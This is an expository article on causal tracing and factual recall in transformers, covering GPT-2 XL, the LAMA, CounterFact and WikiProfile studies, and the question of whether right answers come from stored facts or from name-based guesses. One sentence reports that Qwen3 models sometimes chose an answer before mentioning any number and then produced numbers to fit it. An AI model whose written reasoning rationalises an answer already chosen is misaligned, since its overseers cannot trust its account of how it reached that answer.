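# Causal tracing of factual recall and whether correct answers rest on stored facts

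## Factual prompts, transformers and right answers reached by luck

A language model is a program that takes text and predicts what comes next. Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a model may continue with "Sweden". This is correct, since Lindgren, who wrote the children's book *Pippi Longstocking*, came from the Swedish town of Vimmerby. It is much less clear how the model arrived at the answer.

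*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt about Lindgren that a model can correctly complete with "Sweden" in two ways. The model may have learned an association between Lindgren and Sweden from its training text. Or it may have learned nothing about Lindgren in particular and be using a rule of thumb that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden, which happens to be true of her. Both produce the same word, so a test that only marks answers right or wrong can't distinguish them.

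Much of the research into where models store facts starts from answers that the model got right. The best-known tool is causal tracing, which corrupts the model's representation of the subject's name and then restores internal states one at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. Reading the results as showing where facts are stored assumes that the right answers came from stored facts.

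### From prompt to next token

The models are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Much of the work on factual recall uses GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, but anyone can download it and read or overwrite any number inside it.

A transformer works on tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the tokenizer splits the Lindgren prompt into seven tokens: *Ast*, *rid*, *Lind*, *gren*, *was*, *born*, *in*. The model turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 XL is a list of 1,600 numbers. At this stage, the vector depends only on the token and its position in the sequence.

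That vector is the first version of the hidden state at its position. It then goes through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL, and every layer adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the contribution of attention and $m_i^{(l)}$ that of the MLP layer. Since each layer adds to a running total, many researchers call the sequence of hidden states at a position the residual stream, the view that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also takes. For the Lindgren prompt the result is a grid of 7 × 48 = 336 hidden states, one for each token after each layer. Causal tracing takes its measurements on this grid.

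Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes three kinds of vector from the hidden states: queries, keys and values. The match between a query at one position and the keys at others determines how much weight each of those positions gets, and the values carry the information that moves (*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, 2025). A head at *in* could use this to retrieve information from *gren*. In GPT-type models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The hidden states at *gren*, the last subject token, can therefore reflect the whole name but not "was born in", so what the model computes about Lindgren there doesn't depend on the question.

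The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately. In GPT-2 XL it takes in $x$, the hidden state from the layer below plus what attention has just added, and its output is

$$m = B\,\sigma(A\,\gamma(x))$$

The layer rescales the incoming state ($\gamma$), multiplies it by one matrix ($A$), applies a simple nonlinear function ($\sigma$) and multiplies the result by a second matrix ($B$). Researchers often describe this as a memory that maps keys to values. The first matrix responds to patterns in the incoming state, and the second supplies the information associated with them. The arithmetic doesn't restrict these patterns to individuals. Either the full name Astrid Lindgren or a Scandinavian-looking surname could be a pattern associated with "Swedish".

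After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state at the final position, *in*, and multiplies it by one more matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If the logit for "Sweden" is 2 higher than the logit for "Stockholm", "Sweden" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable, whatever the other logits are.

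The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights, which training sets and which stay the same from prompt to prompt. The hidden states and the attention and MLP outputs are activations, which the model computes anew for each prompt. A fact the model has learned must be in the weights somehow, since nothing else persists between prompts. But causal tracing restores activations, through which the model computes its answer, so drawing conclusions about the weights from its results requires a further argument.

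### Fact triples, LAMA and CounterFact

To test thousands of facts, researchers write each one as a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Astrid Lindgren, born in, Sweden). They then insert the subject into a template for the relation, such as "[X] was born in", to make a prompt that leaves out the object.

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built an influential collection of this kind, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), from four sources. The largest, T-REx, supplies 34,039 triples across 41 relations from Wikidata, a structured database related to Wikipedia. Google-RE adds 5,527 facts about where and when people were born and where they died. ConceptNet contributes 11,458 common-sense facts, such as that ravens can fly. The remaining 305 items are quiz-like questions from the SQuAD dataset, which the team rewrote as sentences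 with a gap. Every object is a single token. The model ranks about 21,000 candidate tokens for the gap, and the main score, precision at one, is the share of items on which the correct object comes first.

The dataset came with a definition under which a model knows a fact if it successfully predicts the object. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) list well over a dozen later works that follow the same protocol, including studies of recall and editing. They also note that the protocol requires a right answer to only one wording. A model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin counts as knowing the fact, even if it completes a rephrased version with Hamburg.

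The best model Petroni and colleagues tested was BERT-large, a Google model that fills in a missing word from the text on both sides of it. They warned that it had not necessarily succeeded "for the right reasons", since it might have learned only which subjects and objects tend to occur together.

Their own baseline shows how often a model could be right without using the subject. For each relation, it ranks the most common objects first, whatever the subject. On T-REx it reached 22.0% precision, against 32.3% for BERT-large. The gap depends heavily on the kind of relation. Where each subject has its own object, as with capitals and countries, the baseline scored 1.8% and BERT-large 74.5%. Where many subjects share one object, as with birthplaces, the scores were 23.9% and 34.2%. Where subjects and objects can each have several partners, they were 22.0% and 24.3%. The baseline has a slight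 advantage because it takes its counts from the test data, and similar scores do not mean that the two got the same items right. Still, a correct answer on a relation like birthplace is weak evidence that the model used the subject.

A wrong answer to one LAMA item illustrates the same difficulty. When asked to complete "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in", BERT-large ranked Rome first, followed by Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. The item counts as a miss because the right answer is Florence. But all five cities are Italian, so if the template had required a country, the model might well have answered correctly based only on the Italian name.

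Petroni and colleagues argued that their scores are a lower bound on what a model knows, because another template might have drawn out an answer that theirs missed. They are right that a poorly worded template can make the score too low, but their argument doesn't account for lucky guesses, which make it too high.

Meng and colleagues introduced the CounterFact dataset to test whether an edit to a model had changed a fact or only a phrase. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true triple with a false object. One record's true triple places the headquarters of Gazi University in Ankara, and its false object is Glasgow. The record includes the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" and two paraphrases of it. It also has ten prompts about other subjects for which Ankara is correct, such as the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society, and several openings for free text,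 such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including". Someone who had never heard of the Turkish Historical Society could reasonably guess Ankara from the name. The dataset has only 749 distinct objects, so the same answers recur often.

For causal tracing, Meng and colleagues needed facts that GPT-2 XL already "knew", and they selected them by correct completion:

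1. They filled the templates with facts from CounterFact and let the model continue each prompt greedily, always taking the most probable next token.
2. They kept a text if the model named the correct object before any other capitalized word.
3. They took everything up to that object as the new prompt, and drew 1,000 such prompts at random.

The model gave the correct token an average probability of 27.0% on these prompts, so "known" did not mean nearly certain. The procedure also did not check what the answer depended on. Because the model had written part of some prompts itself, a few deny the fact they were meant to express. Among 1,209 known CounterFact items for GPT-2 XL, Saynova and colleagues found eight that contain "not". One is "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", where "French" counts as the correct continuation. They also flagged 510 of the 1,209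 as items the model might have answered correctly because of a name cue or the wording of the prompt.

### True by luck

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. On the traditional analysis, a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) explains. Gettier showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) that a justified belief can still be true by luck. In his example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion was true and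 justified, but he did not know it, because his evidence was about Jones's coins and the conclusion was true because of his own. Philosophers call this kind of accident epistemic luck.

Writers on AI have since borrowed the idea. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies it to systems that take the right action but explain it wrongly. The Lindgren prompt is a simpler case, closer to Smith's situation than to a coin toss, because a name is decent evidence. Swedish parents tend to give their children Swedish names, so a model that relies on names will be right far more often than chance. But Astrid Lindgren's birthplace, which makes that model's answer true, plays no part in producing it, since the model would answer "Sweden" just as readily for a Lindgren from Minnesota.

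The comparison has its limits, since Gettier wrote about people with beliefs and reasons, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether a language model can know anything. The experiments can proceed without settling that disagreement. They only have to establish whether a model completes a factual prompt correctly because it learned that fact about that subject, or whether its completion just happens to match the fact.

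## The difference between encoding a fact, recalling it and relying on it

Petroni and colleagues counted a fact as known whenever the model ranked the correct object first. Anyone who concludes from this that the model answered from a stored fact is making three claims: that the weights encode the fact, that the model can recall it when asked, and that the model relied on it for this answer. An experiment that supports one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

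### The three claims

A model's weights encode the fact (Federico Fellini, born in, Italy) if they contain a learned association between the subject, relation and object that is strong enough to make the model favour "Italy" over other countries in at least some circumstances. A rule about Italian-sounding names doesn't count, since it contains nothing about Fellini. The association may extend over many layers, in a form that nobody knows how to read.

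The model can recall the fact if it uses this association to produce the object when asked for it. Success can depend on the question's wording, on its direction (from the person to the country or the reverse) and on whether the model writes out reasoning first. A claim about recall is therefore incomplete without these conditions.

An answer relies on the fact if the association is at work in the run that produced the answer. This is a claim about what would have happened without it. Let $W$ be the model's weights and $W^-$ the same weights with only this association removed. If $o$ is the correct object, $u$ its strongest rival and $z$ the logits, the association adds

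$$\Delta = (z_o - z_u)_{W} - (z_o - z_u)_{W^-}$$

to the lead of the correct answer. If $\Delta$ is positive, the association contributed. If $o$ no longer comes first under $W^-$, the answer depended on it. Nobody can yet remove one association and leave everything else intact, so real experiments only approximate this comparison.

Recalling a fact and relying on it both require that the weights encode it, but encoding guarantees neither. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus and the expected answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and "Volvo Buses" didn't appear once in 1,000 sampled answers. The team also trained a probe, a linear classifier that uses the model's hidden state for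 a question and a candidate answer to estimate whether the answer is right. The probe ranked the correct name higher in all eight possible pairings of a correct name with an incorrect one, while the model's output probabilities did so in three.

They repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe ranked more pairs correctly than any score based on the models' outputs, by a relative average of 40% (57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama). In 9% of the questions, it put the correct answer first even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. The bus is a poor example because the question contains the word "Volvo", which alone could lead a probe to favour the right answer. Spouse questions can contain a similar cue, since couples often share a surname. The team trained the probe on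 other facts, so it can't have memorized the test answers, but it may have learned such cues. But the wrong candidates were mostly the model's own guesses, so they are hard to rule out on general plausibility, and the probe did better for every relation in every model.

A model may also recall a fact without relying on it. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. They did the same for the populations of cities, the heights of buildings and seven other attributes. Ranking the two items by the model's own numbers gave the right answer substantially more often than asking the model to compare them. The comparisons were swayed by which item came first in the question, which was more famous, and which had a name that tends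 to occur near words like "longest". Qwen3-1.7B, for example, was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to choose. For the smallest models, a simple regression on such cues predicted the choice better than the model's own numbers did. For the largest, with up to 32 billion parameters, the numbers were the better predictor.

A model that can state the lengths of the Nile and another river may still pick the Nile as the longer one because it is famous. The evidence for this is indirect, since Lehmann and colleagues looked only at outputs and didn't alter a stored length to see whether the comparison changed. The lengths the models gave also varied somewhat with the wording of the question.

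### What each claim needs as evidence

A single correct answer under favourable conditions can be enough to show that the weights encode a fact, if there is good reason to rule out a guess. Showing recall requires more evidence, because one correct completion may depend on the prompt template, so the model should give the same answer across different wordings.

However, getting the same answer across wordings doesn't rule out a heuristic. A rule that maps Italian names to Italy gives the same answer for every wording, because they all contain the name. To rule it out, an experimenter has to show that the answer depends on this subject and this relation. One way is to substitute a subject who has an Italian name but was born in another country. Another is to ask a question about Fellini whose answer isn't Italy, to check that the model doesn't answer "Italy" to every question about him.

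Showing that a model relies on an encoded fact requires an intervention on the encoding that changes the answer, or at least the answer's lead over the alternatives. The intervention has to act on the existing association. If it only adds a new, stronger one, the answer will change whether or not the model was using the old one.

Four cases show how these criteria work.

Suppose a model correctly says that Giulia Ferrante, an obscure violinist invented for this example, was born in Italy, although its training data contained no text about her. The model has guessed from her name, as it might also do with Astrid Lindgren. It encodes no facts about Ferrante, so it has none to recall or rely on. Rewording the question would not expose the guess, but asking about a namesake born elsewhere would.

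The Volvo B58 is the opposite case if the probe is right, because the model encodes the fact but fails to produce it. A benchmark that scores only answers would give this model the same mark as one that had never read about the bus. The stored association might raise the logit for "Volvo", but not enough to make it the top answer, and the model's actual answer, "BMW", doesn't rely on that association.

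An answer that both a fact and a heuristic support is harder to judge. A model that places Fellini in Italy could be using both his name and what it learned about him. Suppose, for simplicity, that their contributions add up. The name adds 4 to the logit for "Italy", the stored fact adds 3, and the strongest rival has a logit of 2. "Italy" leads by 5, which makes it $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as the rival. Without the stored fact, it still leads by 2 and is about 7.4 times as probable. An experiment that records only whether the answer changes would miss the fact's contribution of $\Delta = 3$. Lehmann and colleagues had the same difficulty in their comparisons. When the model's numbers and the surface cues both pointed to the item it chose, the model was almost always right, and they could not attribute the choice to either. They left these items out when they analysed what leads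 a model to use its numbers.

Finally, a model can infer an answer from other facts it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the band Oasis's first gig, at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. A model that had never learned where the gig took place might know that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted early gigs by new bands there, and combine the two facts. Its answer relies on stored facts, one of them about Oasis, but not on the fact in the question. Removing the link between Oasis and Manchester would change the answer. A test that swaps the subject would not reveal that the answer was inferred, because the answer does depend on what the model knows about Oasis.

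### Testing encoding apart from recall

A model may answer a factual question wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but can't recall it. Calderon and colleagues call these cases "empty shelves" and "lost keys". To tell them apart, they built a benchmark, WikiProfile, from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, which most developers include in their training data, and wrote ten questions for each fact.

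Two of the ten questions test encoding by recreating the setting in which the model probably met the fact. For the Scottish band Love and Money, the model receives the Wikipedia text up to the words "along with bassist" and must continue with the name, Bobby Paterson. In the other, the passage ends with a question asking for the bassist. Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two wordings ask for the bassist and two ask for the band. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of these recall questions.

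The models answered each question eight times. If $g(q)$ is the share of correct answers to question $q$, leaving out answers that the grader could not mark clearly right or wrong, the definitions are

$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one encoding question}$$

$$\text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for all four recall questions}$$

When testing encoding, the team always switched off thinking, the intermediate text that many models generate before they answer, to keep a model from working out the missing name step by step. They tested recall with and without thinking, and sorted the facts into five groups. The table gives the percentage of facts in each group for two of the strongest models they tested (Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5) and for two sizes of Gemma 3, a family of smaller open models.

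| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not encoded and not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98.1% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95.3%, but without thinking they could recall only 72.4% and 61.8%. Larger Gemma models encoded far more facts than smaller ones, and a larger share of their failures involved facts they had encoded.

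Some of this gap follows from the definitions. A model that passed each question with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, would pass at least one of two encoding questions 99% of the time but all four recall questions only 66% of the time, which is close to the figures for the strongest models. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so this calculation overstates the effect. Other evidence suggests that the definitions don't explain the whole gap. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. The difference in recall was much wider, with the model able to recall 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones.

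GPT-5 could also recall more of the encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text (82.9%) than when it reversed that order (74%). The team compared formal and conversational wording in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect. Those tests compared overall success, so a model could still recall different facts when the wording changed.

### How thinking helps

Thinking allowed Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 to answer questions about many facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. This is surprising because the questions don't require several steps. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking may simply make answers more varied, so that a model that gave the same wrong venue for Oasis eight times now gives the right one twice. It may let the model infer the venue from other facts. Or it may help the model recall the stored venue,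 for instance by first writing about the band's early days in Manchester.

Models trained to think became more consistent, which variety would not explain. Variety would only help a model find the right answer at least once for more questions. The Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, mostly fit the variety explanation. They found the right answer at least once for more questions but gave it reliably for fewer.

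Inference is harder to separate from recall. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't know, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence for recall, since inference should also work when the fact is missing. But they acknowledge that a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. They favor recall partly because the questions are simple.

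In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so some of the benefit comes from the extra computation, regardless of what the text says. On this benchmark, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler never did as well as real thinking.

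The content of the model's thinking also matters. The team extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, deleted statements that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. This helped more than meaningless text of similar length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model first answered "Jitari Malla". It correctly named Birendra when given its own list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when given filler instead.

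Gekhman and colleagues treat this as recall primed by related facts, but it could equally be a kind of inference. The weights may encode the order in which the kings ruled but no separate association between Birendra and the number ten, in which case the model gets the answer by listing the kings and counting. Whether that counts as recalling the fact depends on whether the order of the kings and Birendra's place in it are one fact or two, and neither study settles this.

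False facts that the model generates while thinking can also lead it to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when every checkable fact in the thinking was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce more errors in both the thinking and the answers, but a smaller difference remained when the team compared answers to the same question.

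Thinking also doesn't guarantee that a model uses what it can recall. In the river experiments, thinking raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 percentage points, but their choices still often conflicted with their own numbers. In some of the written reasoning, the models chose an answer before mentioning any number, then produced numbers to fit it.

### Supplying the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models a much smaller form of help, starting each response with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue greedily. They based this on the fact that people who can't quite retrieve a word often find it when they hear its first sound. They tested 16 open models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English trivia and search questions. Their main results exclude single-token answers, since the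 cue would be the whole answer.

The cue corrected between 21.6% of a model's errors, for the smallest Gemma 3 model, and 48.6%, for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama 3.1 70B made far fewer errors without the cue, which corrected 46.7% of them but also made 4.2% of the model's correct answers wrong. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, and a plausible but wrong one lowered it in both Llama models where the team tried it.

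However, a correct first token reveals part of the answer. Sok and colleagues point out that someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. They accept that recovery with a cue doesn't by itself show encoding, and offer two further pieces of evidence.

Reasoning without a cue tends to correct the same errors that the cue corrects. Of the errors that the cue corrected in Llama 3.1 8B, 77% also disappeared in at least one of 16 attempts with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. Sok and colleagues treat success in one of 16 attempts as a sign of encoding and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues test for encoding without letting the models think first, and they require a majority of correct answers. We would expect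 one success in 16 if reasoning only made the answers more varied, and that explanation is most plausible for the kind of models tested here.

The other evidence comes from a control that swaps cues between questions. The team paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two about places, and gave each question both its own first token and its partner's. They chose pairs in which the model had given both tokens low and similar probabilities. Either cue usually changed the model's answer, but in 60–67% of questions, depending on the model, it was more confident in what followed the correct token, compared with 50% expected by chance. The model therefore has some information about the answer beyond its type, but not necessarily the fact itself. If a question asks where an Italian composer was born, a model whose only information is that the name is Italian should still continue the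 start of "Florence" more confidently than the start of "Kyoto", and matching by answer type doesn't prevent this.

### Limits of behavioural tests

Calderon and colleagues defined encoding by behaviour partly because outsiders can't inspect the weights of models like GPT-5, and partly because researchers disagree about whether methods that use a model's internals measure encoding reliably. Their definition lets researchers compare closed and open models, but leaves the internal mechanism uncertain.

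A model could pass the encoding test without having stored the fact. The Wikipedia passage narrows down the answer, and even with thinking switched off, a model with dozens of layers might combine two other facts to work out the answer before producing the next token. The team tried to limit this by selecting facts that are hard to guess. Failing the test doesn't prove the fact is absent either, since the model may have learned it from a text that describes it quite differently.

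Behaviour is also a poor guide to the form in which a model stores a fact. Most models in the WikiProfile study did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but not when they could choose from four options. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the association in both directions but could not always retrieve it. An association stored in only one direction could also explain the result. When "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can go from the band to Bobby Paterson, the direction in which it read the fact, and check him against the question.

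Finally, these tests show what a model can do across many attempts, but reliance concerns a single run. GPT-5 might complete the Wikipedia passage about a composer correctly eight times out of eight and still infer his birthplace from his name when someone asks where he was born. To find out whether it did, an experimenter would have to change something inside the model during that run and see whether the answer changes.

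## How causal tracing works and what it found

Causal tracing alters a model's hidden states during a run and measures how the answer changes. Meng and colleagues adapted it from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. In their experiments, the cause is the subject's name, the effect is the probability of the correct answer, and the intermediate steps are the hidden states.

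### Three runs of one prompt

The model processes each prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as written, and the experimenter saves all of its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of all the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. The noise is Gaussian, with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors.
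3. In the restored run, the subject's tokens are noisy again, but at one token and one layer the experimenter overwrites the hidden state with the saved clean one. The later layers then carry on without further interference.

Let $P(o)$ and $P_*(o)$ be the probability of the correct object $o$ in the clean and corrupted runs, and $P_*^{i,l}(o)$ its probability when the experimenter restores the state at token $i$ after layer $l$. The total effect (TE) is the probability lost to the noise, and the indirect effect (IE) is the part that one restored state recovers:

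$$\mathrm{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{IE}_{i,l} = P_*^{i,l}(o) - P_*(o)$$

Averaging over $N$ prompts gives the average total effect (ATE) and the average indirect effect (AIE):

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{TE}^{(n)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{AIE}_{i,l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{IE}^{(n)}_{i,l}$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses the example prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the four tokens *The*, *Space*, *Need* and *le* lowers this to 0.001, so the total effect is 0.922. Suppose that restoring the state at *le* after some middle layer raised the probability to 0.462 (an invented figure). The indirect effect of that state would be 0.461, half of the total effect. Later studies often report this fraction to compare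 facts that start from different probabilities.

Meng and colleagues did this for every token and every layer, with ten draws of noise per prompt, so the seven-token Lindgren prompt would need 3,360 restored runs. Since prompts differ in length, they averaged the results over tokens with the same role, such as the last subject token or the last token of the prompt.

### Two peaks in GPT-2 XL

On the 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly, noise lowered the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The remaining 8.5% reflects what the model can predict from the template, plus any trace of the name that survives the noise. Indirect effects measure only increases above this baseline, so tracing largely discounts answers that the template alone would produce. It doesn't discount answers based on how a name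 looks, because the noise disrupts that cue along with everything else about the name.

Restoring states had a strong effect in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers. This effect was inevitable because the model computes its prediction from the last token's final state, so restoring that state completely recovers the clean answer.

The other site was the last subject token in the middle layers, which Meng and colleagues present as a new discovery. Restoring the single hidden state there at layer 15 (of 48, numbered from 0) recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. A plausible explanation is that the state at *le* represents little more than a word fragment in the lowest layers, but by the middle layers it also contains information from the rest of the name and whatever the MLP layers have added. In the upper layers, attention heads at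 the end of the prompt have probably already read the corrupted state, so restoring the clean one there is too late to change much of what they pass on.

Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP layers and of attention separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, since a hidden state is the sum of many such outputs, so they restored ten consecutive layers together. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. Restoring ten layers of attention outputs there, centred on layer 32, raised the probability to 16.5%, about 8 points above its level in the corrupted run.

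The 8.7 points come from one complete hidden state and the 6.6 from ten MLP outputs, so the 6.6 is not the MLP layers' share of the 8.7.

### Freezing the MLP layers

When an experimenter restores a hidden state, all the later layers process it, so its effect may depend on what they do. To test this, Meng and colleagues recorded the MLP outputs at the last subject token during the corrupted run. They then restored a clean hidden state at that token as before, but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. The clean state could then influence the answer only through paths that bypassed those MLP layers.

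With the MLP outputs frozen, clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect, but those in higher layers kept most of theirs. So a clean early state helps only if the MLP layers above it can process it, and above a certain layer that processing is already complete. Freezing attention did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers.

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The gap between the normal and frozen results shrank after layer 8, and they took layers 3 to 8 as the critical range.

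The freezing experiment is the strongest evidence from tracing that MLP layers do something essential at the subject's position, but it doesn't show what they do. A layer that retrieves a fact about Astrid Lindgren would produce the same result as one that applies a rule about Scandinavian surnames, because both would need to process the clean name before they could help.

### The localized-fact hypothesis

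Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers store facts. Under their hypothesis, each of these layers takes in a state that encodes the subject, at the subject's last token, and outputs properties the model has memorized about it. The outputs add up over several layers, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt.

They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, because earlier work had found that reordering a transformer's layers changes its behaviour very little. Hase and colleagues cite other work which found that swapping layers arbitrarily greatly damages the model.

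Meng and colleagues measured how much of the answer's probability came back when they restored particular activations. This directly supports their conclusion about which token matters. The evidence for which module and layers matter is less direct, because it depends on windows of ten layers and on the freezing experiment. They inferred that the MLP weights *store* the fact, and supported this inference with earlier research describing MLP layers as key-value memories.

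Tracing also can't show that the restored state already contains the answer. If the state at *le* only identified the subject as the Space Needle, restoring it could still bring back "Seattle", as long as some later component looked up the city. The freezing experiment makes it unlikely that later MLP layers at the same token do this, but it doesn't test whether attention heads or MLP layers at the end of the prompt do. Meng and colleagues wanted evidence from the weights, so they developed ROME, which rewrites part of a single MLP layer.

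### What a restored state can show

A successful restoration shows that a clean state is sufficient to make the right answer more likely when the rest of the run is corrupted, but not that the state is necessary in a normal run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the difference with a component C that depends on two others, A and B.

Suppose C works only if both A and B do. Restoring A in a corrupted run then has no effect, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A in a clean run would break the output. If C instead needs only one of them, restoring A is enough to recover the output, but corrupting A in a clean run has no effect, because B still works.

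In transformers, some attention heads depend on the output of earlier heads, and others act as backups that become active only when another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of what the model lost. Restoring the state at the last subject token could therefore recover an answer that the undamaged model produces mainly by another path.

The reverse experiment damages a component in a clean run to test whether that component is necessary. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) includes such a test, using prompts in which a condition such as a year determines the right answer, as when asking who held an office. In four open models, the information that certain attention heads read from the last subject token was causally important for answers the models had originally got right, so this token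 matters in undamaged runs too. But the models also had a more direct route, in which the final position reads the year itself and the MLP layers there use it to favor the right object. The contributions of the two routes added up, and most prompts used both.

The effect of restoring a state also includes the work of all the layers below it, because the state was saved from a run in which those layers processed the clean name. If the weights of layer 4 held the association between the Space Needle and Seattle, and layers 5 to 15 only passed the result on, restoring the state after layer 15 would still bring back "Seattle". Hase and colleagues accept that tracing shows where a model's representations contain factual information, but they consider where to change the weights a separate question.

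Meng and colleagues also show several individual facts that don't fit the average pattern. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was mainly "Madame". The model seems to have used that title as a cue, since a French city is a good guess for anyone with a French title. In a prompt about a musician, no part of the name was decisive. The model answered with low confidence and seemed to guess the piano from the word "performing".

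They also chose the best ten-layer MLP window separately for each prompt. This raised the average probability of the right answer to 23.6%, close to the 27.0% in clean runs. The best fixed position and layer range reached only 15.0%. Picking the highest of many noisy measurements exaggerates this difference, but the difference also suggests that the best place to restore varies between facts, as Hase and colleagues later found in GPT-J.

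### Noise, windows and metrics

The early peak appears more or less pronounced depending partly on the experimenter's choices, including the noise. When Meng and colleagues used a third of their usual amount, the model's answers barely got worse, so there was little to restore. The pattern persisted with other kinds of strong noise and when they also corrupted the token after the subject.

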